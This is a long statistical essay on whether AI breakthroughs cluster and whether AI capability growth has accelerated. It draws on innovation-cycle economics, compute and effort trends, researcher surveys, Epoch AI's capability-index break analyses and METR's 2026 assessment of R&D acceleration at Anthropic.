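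Economists have argued for decades over whether landmark inventions cluster. In 1939 Joseph Schumpeter linked long economic upswings to major innovations. As Silverberg (2003) points out in *Long Waves*, Schumpeter thought that a radical innovation attracts a swarm of imitators and improvements, but he never quite claimed that unrelated radical innovations come together. Later writers nonetheless took him to mean that major innovations arrive in clusters about fifty years apart.

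In 1975 Gerhard Mensch argued that firms neglect radical ideas while existing products are profitable and turn to them in depressions, when they have little to lose. Critics replied that his list of innovations came from a book that was never meant to be a representative sample. Alfred Kleinknecht combined several lists and counted an innovation once for each list it appeared on. This repeated counting can create clusters by itself. If every event counts three times, the variance is three times the mean even when the events are independent.

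Silverberg also criticises how Kleinknecht and Solomou tested for clusters. Their tests assumed that yearly counts follow a bell curve, which describes small whole numbers poorly. They also split the record into periods based on supposed long waves, which risks picking out stretches that were busy or quiet by chance. Silverberg and his colleague Lehnert used a Poisson process as the null hypothesis. They found that the rate of basic innovations rose by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the list. After they removed this trend, the counts still varied more than expected from a Poisson process.

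In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) took this further by using Poisson regression to fit a curve to the rate over time. They merged two earlier lists, counted each innovation once, and used the earliest date when the lists disagreed. A negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted the data significantly better than a Poisson model with the same or a more complicated trend. They found no regular cycle and no sign that one cluster helped set off the next. The data supported only overdispersion, the weakest of their definitions of clustering.

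De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, analysed the same merged list, which runs from 1764 to 1976 and has between zero and eight innovations a year. They reached a different conclusion, reporting cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. But they had compared 66 possible cycle lengths and kept the five that fitted best, and even then the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not significant (p = 0.11 and 0.34). They also used a plain Poisson model, which makes p-values too small when the counts are overdispersed. Silverberg and Verspagen's result is therefore more convincing.

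The absence of knock-on effects seems to conflict with Yin and Wang's finding that one record makes another more likely, but the two studies counted different things. Yin and Wang followed repeated attempts at the same task, whereas a list of basic innovations leaves out most refinements and mixes unrelated industries. Silverberg describes another model, in which advances spread between neighbouring technologies and more radical innovations cluster more strongly than minor ones. Yin and Wang's model implies the opposite for radical steps, so an analyst can't predict from theory alone how much AI breakthroughs should cluster.

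### AI booms and winters

Money, students and press attention poured into AI during its booms and fell away during its "winters". The best-known winters followed government funding cuts in the 1970s and the collapse of the market for expert systems in the late 1980s.

A funding wave temporarily changes the rate of breakthroughs without changing its long-run average. Suppose half of all decades are booms that average three breakthroughs, and the other half are winters that average one. The mean is then two per decade and the variance is three, of which two comes from ordinary chance and one from the alternation between booms and winters. A test that finds more breakthroughs in the latest boom may have detected a real increase in those years, but that doesn't mean the higher rate will last.

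In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said the current boom looked much like earlier ones in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. Each time, he said, people mainly pointed to impressive demonstrations of things machines could not do before. He had already argued in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, on Overcoming Bias, that the new prediction methods were useful mostly on rare, very large problems, and that a boom based on grander hopes must soon end.

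In a later interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that booms come roughly every 30 years, and his list also included the 1910s. The dates are loose enough to fit many patterns, and the first two booms came before AI existed as a field, so they must have been about machines more generally. Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, gives another reason for caution. Many economic and political series fluctuate on all timescales, and their slowest swings are the largest. In such a series, the strongest apparent cycle will be about half as long as the record, so seventy years of AI would seem to have a 35-year cycle even if it had none.

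Part of Hanson's claim has not held up well. He said in the podcast that the boom was near its end, or at least past its peak. Yet The National Memo's *Expert Warns That AI Bust Is Now Inevitable* (2026) quotes Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, who puts AI investment in 2026 at about $700 billion. Hanson also said that the relative value of technology firms would rise sharply if investors expected AI to transform the economy, and that it had risen less than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Since early 2024, 42 AI-related companies have accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, according to a J.P. Morgan analysis in Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026).

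The present boom also has rapid revenue growth behind it, not only demonstrations. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts OpenAI's revenue growth in 2025 at 200–300% and Anthropic's at about 800%. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. The post calls growth above 100% a year nearly unprecedented for companies that already have billions in revenue.

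Hanson could still be right that this boom will end as others did. Ramzanali thinks that companies have overinvested and that a bust is coming. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *After the Bubble Bursts* that shares in the companies building the largest data centres were down 27% from their peak, though he did not think this settled whether the boom was turning. But we would learn little about the technology from a crash. Planet Money notes that railways transformed the economy even though a railway bubble ended in the Panic of 1873. A crash could slow later breakthroughs by cutting budgets, but the earlier ones would still count.

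### Why short records hide real clusters

Earthquake research shows why it is risky to correct for clustering only if a check finds some. Several of the largest earthquakes ever recorded struck between 1952 and 1964, and several more between 2004 and 2011. Two research teams tested the worldwide record and concluded that a Poisson process could explain it.

In *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, Dimer de Oliveira (2018) measured how often tests for clustering detect clusters known to be present. He simulated 10,000 records of 110 years in which every earthquake belonged to a 15-year burst, with about three bursts per century and about four earthquakes per decade within each burst. A common test of the gaps between events detected the clustering in about 40% of the records, and a test of the number of events per period detected it in about 20%. The best test, which measured the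 time spanned by several consecutive events, detected it in 70–80%, but he had given that test the true long-run rate, which a real analyst would not know.

His simulated records averaged about 13 earthquakes each, close to the 14 breakthroughs that a seventy-year list might contain. So failing to find clustering in such a list is weak evidence that the breakthroughs are independent.

### Correcting a test for clustering

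The simplest correction is to estimate the ratio of the variance to the mean, φ, and divide the test statistic by √φ. If φ is 3, a statistic of 2.6 becomes 2.6/√3, or about 1.5, and the two-sided p-value rises from 0.009 to 0.13. The number of events needed for a given power rises in proportion to φ, so at the same φ, detecting a tripling of the rate would take about 87 events instead of 29.

To estimate φ, the analyst divides the record into equal periods and compares each count with the number expected:

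φ = [sum of (observed − expected)² / expected] / (number of periods − number of fitted parameters)

For the eleven game wins, the counts by decade from 1956 are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the expected number is the same in every decade, φ is about 1.5, with a rough 95% range of 0.6 to 7. But this treats the steady climb in the counts as random scatter, so correcting with this φ would partly remove the change the analyst is looking for. It is safer to estimate φ around a fitted trend. An exponential trend gives a φ of about 0.2, which shows no overdispersion. Seven counts are too few to make either figure reliable, and counting by decade hides any bunching within a decade.

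An analyst who already has reasons to group certain events can also estimate φ by adding up the squares of the group sizes and dividing by the total number of events. The strict merging rule put the eleven wins into one group of four, one of two and five single wins, so φ is (16 + 4 + 5)/11, or about 2.3. This lowers the Laplace statistic from 2.6 to 1.7 and raises p to 0.08. Counting each of the seven groups as a single event gave almost the same result.

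Negative binomial regression builds the extra variation into the model. A count with mean m has variance m + αm², where α measures the clustering and is zero for a Poisson process. *Negative binomial and mixed Poisson regression* (Lawless, 1987) compares this approach with quasi-likelihood methods, which keep a simple model of the mean and adjust the variance separately, as dividing by √φ does. Davis and Wu extended the negative binomial model to time series of counts. The model's main limitation here is that it fits equally well whether breakthroughs trigger each other or funding waves raise and lower the rate, so the analyst can't tell from a good fit which of these happened.

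A self-exciting model, which seismologists use for aftershocks, describes the triggering directly. Each event raises the rate for a while, and the effect then fades:

rate at time t = μ + sum over earlier events of a × e^(−b × time since that event)

Here μ is the rate of new starts, and each event directly triggers a/b others on average. Over long periods, the variance of the event count is 1/(1 − a/b)² times its mean, so a variance three times the mean implies that each breakthrough directly triggers about 0.42 others. The model can separate a rise in new starts from a rise in follow-ups, but it has three parameters even when all are held constant, and 14 events are too few to estimate them well.

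For a list that short, counting clusters is usually the most practical choice, provided the analyst sets the merging rule beforehand. The cluster count measures how often new lines of work begin. Estimating how many breakthroughs to expect in the next decade also requires the average cluster size, because clusters twice as large would double the number of breakthroughs even if they came no more often.

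## Separating a higher rate from greater effort

Breakthroughs could come more often simply because more people are looking for them. If a field doubles its number of researchers and makes twice as many breakthroughs, the rate per year has doubled, but each researcher is no more productive than before. A list of dates can't distinguish this from a field where the same number of people have become twice as productive. For that, the analyst also needs a measure of effort:

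breakthroughs per year = effort × productivity

Effort can be measured by the number of researchers, the number of papers or the amount of computing. Productivity is the number of breakthroughs per unit of effort. If effort triples while productivity halves, the rate of breakthroughs rises by 50%.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) found that the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents double about every ten years. At that pace, they grow 128-fold (2^7) in seventy years. If breakthroughs came at a constant rate over that period, the number per paper must have fallen 128-fold. For example, a field that began with one breakthrough per 5,000 papers would end with one per 640,000. The paper's data cover only about five decades, so the seventy-year figure assumes that the number of papers grew equally fast before the data begin.

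### Estimating the two parts

The analyst can build effort into a Poisson regression, the method that Silverberg and Verspagen used for basic innovations:

ln(expected breakthroughs in year t) = ln(effort in year t) + a + b × t

Statisticians call the effort term an offset, because the regression does not estimate a coefficient for it. The constant a sets productivity at the start, and b is its yearly growth. If b is zero, breakthroughs per unit of effort have not changed. Running the regression again without the offset gives the growth of the breakthrough rate.

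When the eleven game wins are counted by decade, the regression without an offset estimates that their rate grew by 69% a decade. If the number of papers doubled every decade, wins per paper fell by about 16% a decade (1.69/2 = 0.84). The 95% interval runs from a 43% fall to a 25% rise, so the data are consistent with no change in wins per paper. Merging the wins into seven events gives a 29% fall a decade, and the interval still includes no change.

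The two-period test leads to the same conclusion. If the number of papers doubled every decade, 92% of the seventy years' papers appeared in the second half. With a constant number of wins per paper, about ten of the eleven wins should fall in that half, and ten did. The list therefore fits a constant number of wins per paper almost exactly, although it fits a constant number per year poorly (p = 0.01).

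The offset assumes that twice the effort brings twice as many breakthroughs. Teams often duplicate each other's work, so a more flexible model raises effort to a power θ. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) allows a rough estimate of θ. It asked machine-learning researchers how much less progress the past decade would have brought with half the researcher effort, and the median of 71 answers was 30% less. If breakthroughs respond to effort as progress does, 0.5^θ = 0.7 and θ is about 0.5. A 128-fold rise in effort would then raise the rate only about 12-fold, even if nothing else had changed.

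An analyst could instead try to estimate θ from the list of dates, but this fails if effort grew by a constant percentage each year. The logarithm of effort is then linear in time, like b × t, so the analyst can't use the regression to distinguish diminishing returns from falling productivity.

The choice of effort measure can matter even more. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) counted AI preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. The number posted per hour rose 148-fold from 1994 to 2019, whereas a count of papers that doubled every ten years would have grown less than sixfold. Part of the difference is probably due to researchers becoming more likely to post preprints. The preprint count is closer to a measure of effort than of breakthroughs, although Tang and colleagues treat each preprint as an innovation.

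Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that available computing power doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, if the number of breakthroughs per unit of computing power had stayed constant, 97% of them would have come in the last decade. Only four of the eleven game wins did, so wins per unit of computing power have fallen sharply, while wins per paper have hardly changed.

### Steady growth and the five-to-one ratio

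Douglas and Verstyuk also built an index of machine learning progress, much like a stock-market index. It uses 8,858 benchmarks from the website Papers With Code, each combining a task and a dataset. For each day, they took the results that beat the previous best and averaged the percentage improvements, giving more weight to benchmarks with more results so far. They then multiplied this average by the ratio of benchmarks improved that day to benchmarks added in the past year. The product is the index's growth for that day, which compounds daily.

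Suppose the site added 100 benchmarks in the past year and two records are broken today, one by 10% on a benchmark with 30 results and the other by 2% on a benchmark with 10. The average improvement, weighted by number of results, is 8%, so the index grows by 8% × 2/100 = 0.16%.

Dividing by the number of recent benchmarks prevents the index from rising just because there are more of them. But the index still depends on how people report their results. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as a 5.6% improvement, while the same result reported as a fall in error rate from 10% to 5% counts as a 50% improvement.

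To explain why papers and patents grow so much more slowly than computing, they used a standard formula from economics:

output = A × computing^0.2 × labour^0.8

Here A stands for everything else that affects productivity. The exponents come from US accounts for research and development firms, where about 80% of the value added goes to payroll. In a competitive market, an input's share of income should equal its exponent. Doubling computing power therefore multiplies output by only 2^0.2, or 1.15, so doubling output takes five doublings of computing power. At two years each, they take ten years, which gives the ratio of five to one.

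The formula gives a ten-year doubling of output only if labour and A add nothing. But the number of US computer scientists grew faster than the overall workforce, especially before 2000. If it had doubled every twenty years, the formula would give a doubling of output every seven years. Either A fell, meaning that the same people and computers produced less, or the exponent for computing is too high. Douglas and Verstyuk describe the exponent of 0.2 as a possible upper limit.

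Growth has also not been equally fast everywhere. The index and several individual benchmarks double every two and a half to three years, and patents have grown about that fast since 2012. One proposed explanation is that AI now gets a larger share of all computing. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. But under the paper's formula, a sixfold increase in computing raises output by only 43%, while output that doubled every three years would grow 16-fold over the same period. If computing for AI had instead doubled every six months, as it did for individual milestone models, output would double every two and a half years. In that case, greater effort could explain the recent speed-up without any rise in productivity.

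They also report that the AI winters do not stand out from the long-run trend. This is weak evidence against funding waves, because their data before 2000 have only one point per decade, and a slump from 1974 to 1980 could easily fall between two points.

### When constant growth counts as acceleration

Suppose a field makes one breakthrough in its first decade, two in its second, four in its third and so on, up to 64 in its seventh. The number of breakthroughs per year has risen 64-fold, but the percentage growth from each decade to the next has stayed the same, so the graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. People can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether AI has sped up, because they are using different measures.

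In this example the seventh decade has 64 breakthroughs, more than the 63 in the previous six decades combined. But every earlier decade also had more than all the decades before it, so people at any point in the record could have said they were living through an exceptional time.

The null hypothesis has to match the claim. A test would correctly reject a constant rate here, because breakthroughs do come more often. But the claim that the trend itself has recently changed needs a test against constant percentage growth, which this record would give no reason to reject.

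### Training compute and harder ideas

The amount of computing used to train individual milestone models shows the change in effort most clearly. Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, who assembled the original version of Epoch AI's dataset, divided the history of training compute into three eras.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 18 months | 1.6 times |
| 2010–2022 | 6 months | 4 times |
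| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 10 months | 2.3 times |

The large-scale models form a separate group that began with 100 to 1,000 times more computing than models on the main trend, so their slower growth was not a return to the old pace. Computing that doubles every six months grows as much in 12 years as computing that doubles every 18 months grows in 36 years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. The leading AI companies increased their total staff two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

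Training compute leaves out most of the research behind a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used the rest. A company that puts more of its computing into one very large run could raise its training compute while trying fewer ideas.

Economists have found that ideas are getting harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that steady progress in these industries required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI with a simple relation:

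growth in efficiency = return to research × growth in research effort

Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. They estimate that both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1. They call this calibration very rough, partly because AI companies publish little about their research spending.

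In a simple version of the model with that return, constant effort would add the same amount of efficiency each year instead of multiplying it. After ten years, efficiency would be about 12 times higher with constant effort and 59,049 times higher if effort kept tripling. Most of the growth therefore depends on continued increases in effort.

Measured productivity also depends on how a breakthrough is defined. If every tripling of efficiency counts as one breakthrough, the rate has stayed at one a year, while breakthroughs per unit of effort have fallen by two-thirds every year. But each tripling is a larger absolute gain than the one before, so a threshold based on absolute gains would make productivity look much steadier.

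### What researchers report

Researchers' own impressions are another check. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson guessed that the parts of AI he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at a conference he attended roughly agreed. He kept asking experts he met until 2017, for a total of about 15 according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. He asked about each field as it had been defined twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't pick only the areas that had later done well.

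AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists nine answers about acceleration, counting the conference group as one. The three from 2012 reported no acceleration. Of the six from 2014 to 2016, four reported acceleration and two reported a slowdown. The page's summary mentions only one report of acceleration, but its table has four. Three of those four dated the acceleration to the previous two to five years, which suggests that it began between 2011 and 2013. That fits the rise of deep learning and the faster growth in training compute, but the sample is tiny and Hanson chose the respondents informally.

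Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he trusted such answers more than direct forecasts of human-level AI, because people who have spent twenty years on a problem know which obstacles remain. He added that past experience is a useful guide only if the kinds of problems, tools and incentives stay similar.

A larger survey asked about acceleration directly. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The survey asked researchers to divide their time in their area into two halves and say which had seen faster progress. The paper's table gives 65% for the second half, 11% for the first and 24% for about equal. (Its text says 67% and 10%.)

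AI Impacts repeated the question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that, again, most of those who answered the question chose the second half.

These results are consistent with either steady exponential growth or a change in the trend. The median career in the 2016 survey was six years. If progress per year doubles every ten years, the last three years of such a career bring 23% more progress than the first three. If it doubles every three years, they bring twice as much. In both cases, most respondents could truthfully say that progress had become faster, and so could respondents in every later survey. The answers also cover too short a time to compare recent progress with that of the 1970s. The median time in an area was five years in the 2023 survey, so the typical respondent was comparing two periods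 of two and a half years.

People may also join areas that are already speeding up, and may remember recent advances more vividly. Researchers could look for a change in the trend by asking survey respondents how much progress has sped up and comparing the answers from different years.

### Research done by AI systems

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that research effort could soon grow much faster than companies can hire. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast, because models are becoming more capable and cheaper to run while the supply of computing increases. This growth has little effect on total research while AI does only a small part of it, but a large effect once AI contributes nearly as much as people do.

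An invented example shows how abrupt the change could be. Human effort starts at 100 units and grows 4% a year, while AI effort starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold a year. The last column assumes that the rate of breakthroughs rises with the square root of total effort, as the 2016 survey roughly suggests.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Rate of breakthroughs compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
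| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 1 | 104 | 10 | 114 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 108 | 100 | 208 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 112 | 1,000 | 1,112 | 3.3 times |

The rate barely changes during two years of tenfold growth in AI effort, then more than doubles in the third year. An analyst who looked only at the first two years would have little reason to expect that increase.

The example's weakest assumption is that human and AI effort are interchangeable. AI systems might write code quickly but still have to wait for experiments to run, or need people to choose which ideas to try. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could limit the gain. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, however efficient that process becomes. They call the result a growth spurt, which in a list of dates would look like a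 cluster of breakthroughs followed by a return to the old rate.

They also calculate when AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing. Their estimates imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If the return to research is 1, progress could keep accelerating only if those 4.5 points at least doubled research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise productivity by roughly half.

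By this estimate the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it was growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Even well below the 15% threshold, AI can raise the rate of breakthroughs as long as companies keep adding people and chips.

Forecasters have been cautious about predicting a large speed-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among forecasters who specialise in AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

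If AI systems come to do much of the research, breakthroughs per human researcher should rise sharply. An analyst who measures effort by the number of human researchers will find a jump in productivity. One who also counts the computing that runs AI researchers may find that effort grew while productivity stayed constant or fell. Both analyses use the same number of breakthroughs per year, but only the second can show whether ideas are still getting harder to find.

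A large jump in the rate would also show up in a list of dates much sooner than the changes people have looked for in the past. If the rate rose from one breakthrough every five years to two a year, the next two years would bring four on average. At the old rate, the chance of four or more in two years is below 0.1%. If the rate only tripled, two years would bring an average of about one breakthrough, and at the old rate the chance of at least one is 33%.

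## Testing capability indexes for a change of slope

A list of dates shows when breakthroughs happened but not how fast AI improved in between. Measuring that speed requires a score that stays comparable for years, which a single benchmark rarely provides. Older models score close to zero on benchmarks hard enough to test today's models, and today's models get nearly full marks on benchmarks that older models could partly pass. Capability indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks.

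### How an index puts models on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They adapted item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here AI models take the place of people, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

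The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If a model's capability is 2 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, the expected score is σ(1), or 73%. If the slope were 3, the expected score would be σ(3), or 95%.

A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that link their benchmarks. The calculation does not use release dates, so it assumes no trend over time.

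The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the original scale and is set at 130 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scored 2.65 and is set at 150. One original unit therefore equals about 24 ECI points.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks. The shortest are single steps in software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems meant to occupy an expert for eight hours. METR judged how hard each task was by how long human experts needed for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time:

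probability of success = σ(slope × (ln horizon − ln task time))

With a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1, a model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR's estimates of AI models' time horizons rise from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to five minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range of about two to 20 hours. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months. It also noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this.

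Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon fairly well from its capability score (R² = 0.85). By their conversion, the best models' average gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 a year, doubling it every four months. A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, and analysts usually look for a change of slope in the logarithm of the time horizon.

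### The break in 2024

Before looking for an acceleration in real data, Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated scores. They fitted two line segments to the best models' scores, used a computer to find where the slope changed, and reported an acceleration if the second slope was at least twice the first. With moderate noise, the method detected a true doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when nothing had accelerated, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

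Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would be only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely with an acceleration as without one. Someone who initially thought an acceleration was 50% likely would raise that to about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

In the real data, they found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The second slope is 1.95 times the first, just under their threshold of two.

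Epoch AI repeated the analysis in December 2025 with 149 models from the previous four years, only 17 of which had set a new high when they came out. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. This is close to the earlier result, as expected with the same method and largely the same benchmarks. The comparison with a single straight line gave a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a break, about as strong as the evidence from the eleven separate game wins. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1.

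The interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models work through a problem in many written steps before answering. They could still have caused the change, because Epoch AI required the two line segments to meet. If scores jump and then climb more steeply, the segments will meet before the jump.

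Epoch AI's later data show how large this effect can be. The line for reasoning models rises by about 14.2 points a year, and the line for other models by about 6.4. In September 2024 the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the lines converge by 7.8 points a year and meet 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A break in April is therefore compatible with a cause that appeared in September.

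The slope before the break is less certain than the slope after it. In the December data, the top score rose from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. It then rose by less than one point until Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024. The pre-break slope of 8.3 points a year averages this fast period and the pause, so part of the later acceleration may be a return to an earlier pace. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not change its conclusions much, but doing so also removes most of the fast period. The early scores are too imprecise to settle the question, since GLaM's could be anywhere from 89 to 116 and GPT-4's from 115 to 133.

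### Four metrics and eight curves

If a line with a break fits the data better than a straight line, that is only weak evidence of a sudden change, because a gradually accelerating curve would also fit better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight curves fit four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working code in five attempts without outside tools.

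| Curve | Score after t years | How the pace changes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | It can jump and then continue at a new slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two segments with a break | It changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c × ln t) | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
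| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A more flexible curve can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, added one more model to the data, and repeated the process. The main measure was the root mean square error over the next six months, a window Epoch AI had chosen in advance. This measure squares each miss, which gives large misses more weight. If a curve misses three scores by 1, 2 and 4 points, for example, the error is √((1 + 4 + 16)/3), or about 2.6 points.

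Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One filled in daily values between records so that a period with more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI then dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

Three of the four metrics accelerated, and separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. On each metric, though, several other accelerating curves did about as well. The data therefore favour some kind of acceleration over a constant pace since 2023, but they don't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing. A single change would lead to a steady new pace, while one form of continuing acceleration would lead to infinite scores at a fixed date.

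WeirdML was the exception because a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break.

The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. No reasoning model was available in June 2024, when the ECI predictions begin, so a forecaster at the time could not have drawn the second line. Scoring on new data penalises a curve for being too flexible, but it does not correct for sorting the models into two groups after seeing which ones did well. The split also can't show which change mattered more, because companies began using more computing for each answer and more reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, at about the same time.

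Epoch AI updated the ECI comparison with data from 1 September 2026. The 13 reasoning models that had set records lay close to a straight line rising 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The most recent record, Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026, was half a point above the line. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5 and no released model in the data had beaten Fable 5, but the two-point gap was within the 90% prediction interval. Scores for released models therefore show one clear change of slope, in 2024, and no clear sign of a second by the end of summer 2026. Epoch AI did not refit the other curves, so a mild further acceleration remains possible.

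### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second acceleration might appear first inside AI companies, because they use their newest models before releasing them. METR investigated this at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks and took no payment.

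METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

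METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them had finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that these models matter to the conclusion. The released models alone could fit a one-off step when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change in pace, but the newer ones continue the steep climb. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

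The estimate depends on METR's choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternatives, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

A company's scores can also rise faster because it is catching up with its rivals. In Epoch AI's public data, Anthropic's best score at the end of September 2025 was 146.9, while GPT-5 had the best score overall, 150.0. By June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 162.5. Anthropic's best score had risen by 15.6 points and the best score overall by 12.5, so about a fifth of Anthropic's gain came from catching up.

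In the public scores, the measured acceleration also depends heavily on the end date. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year. From then until the release of Fable 5, it rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. But Fable 5 still had Anthropic's highest score in the data on 1 September 2026, and measuring to that date lowers the gain to 16.8 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier pace. METR's access to unreleased models helps because it fills in the period after the last public record.

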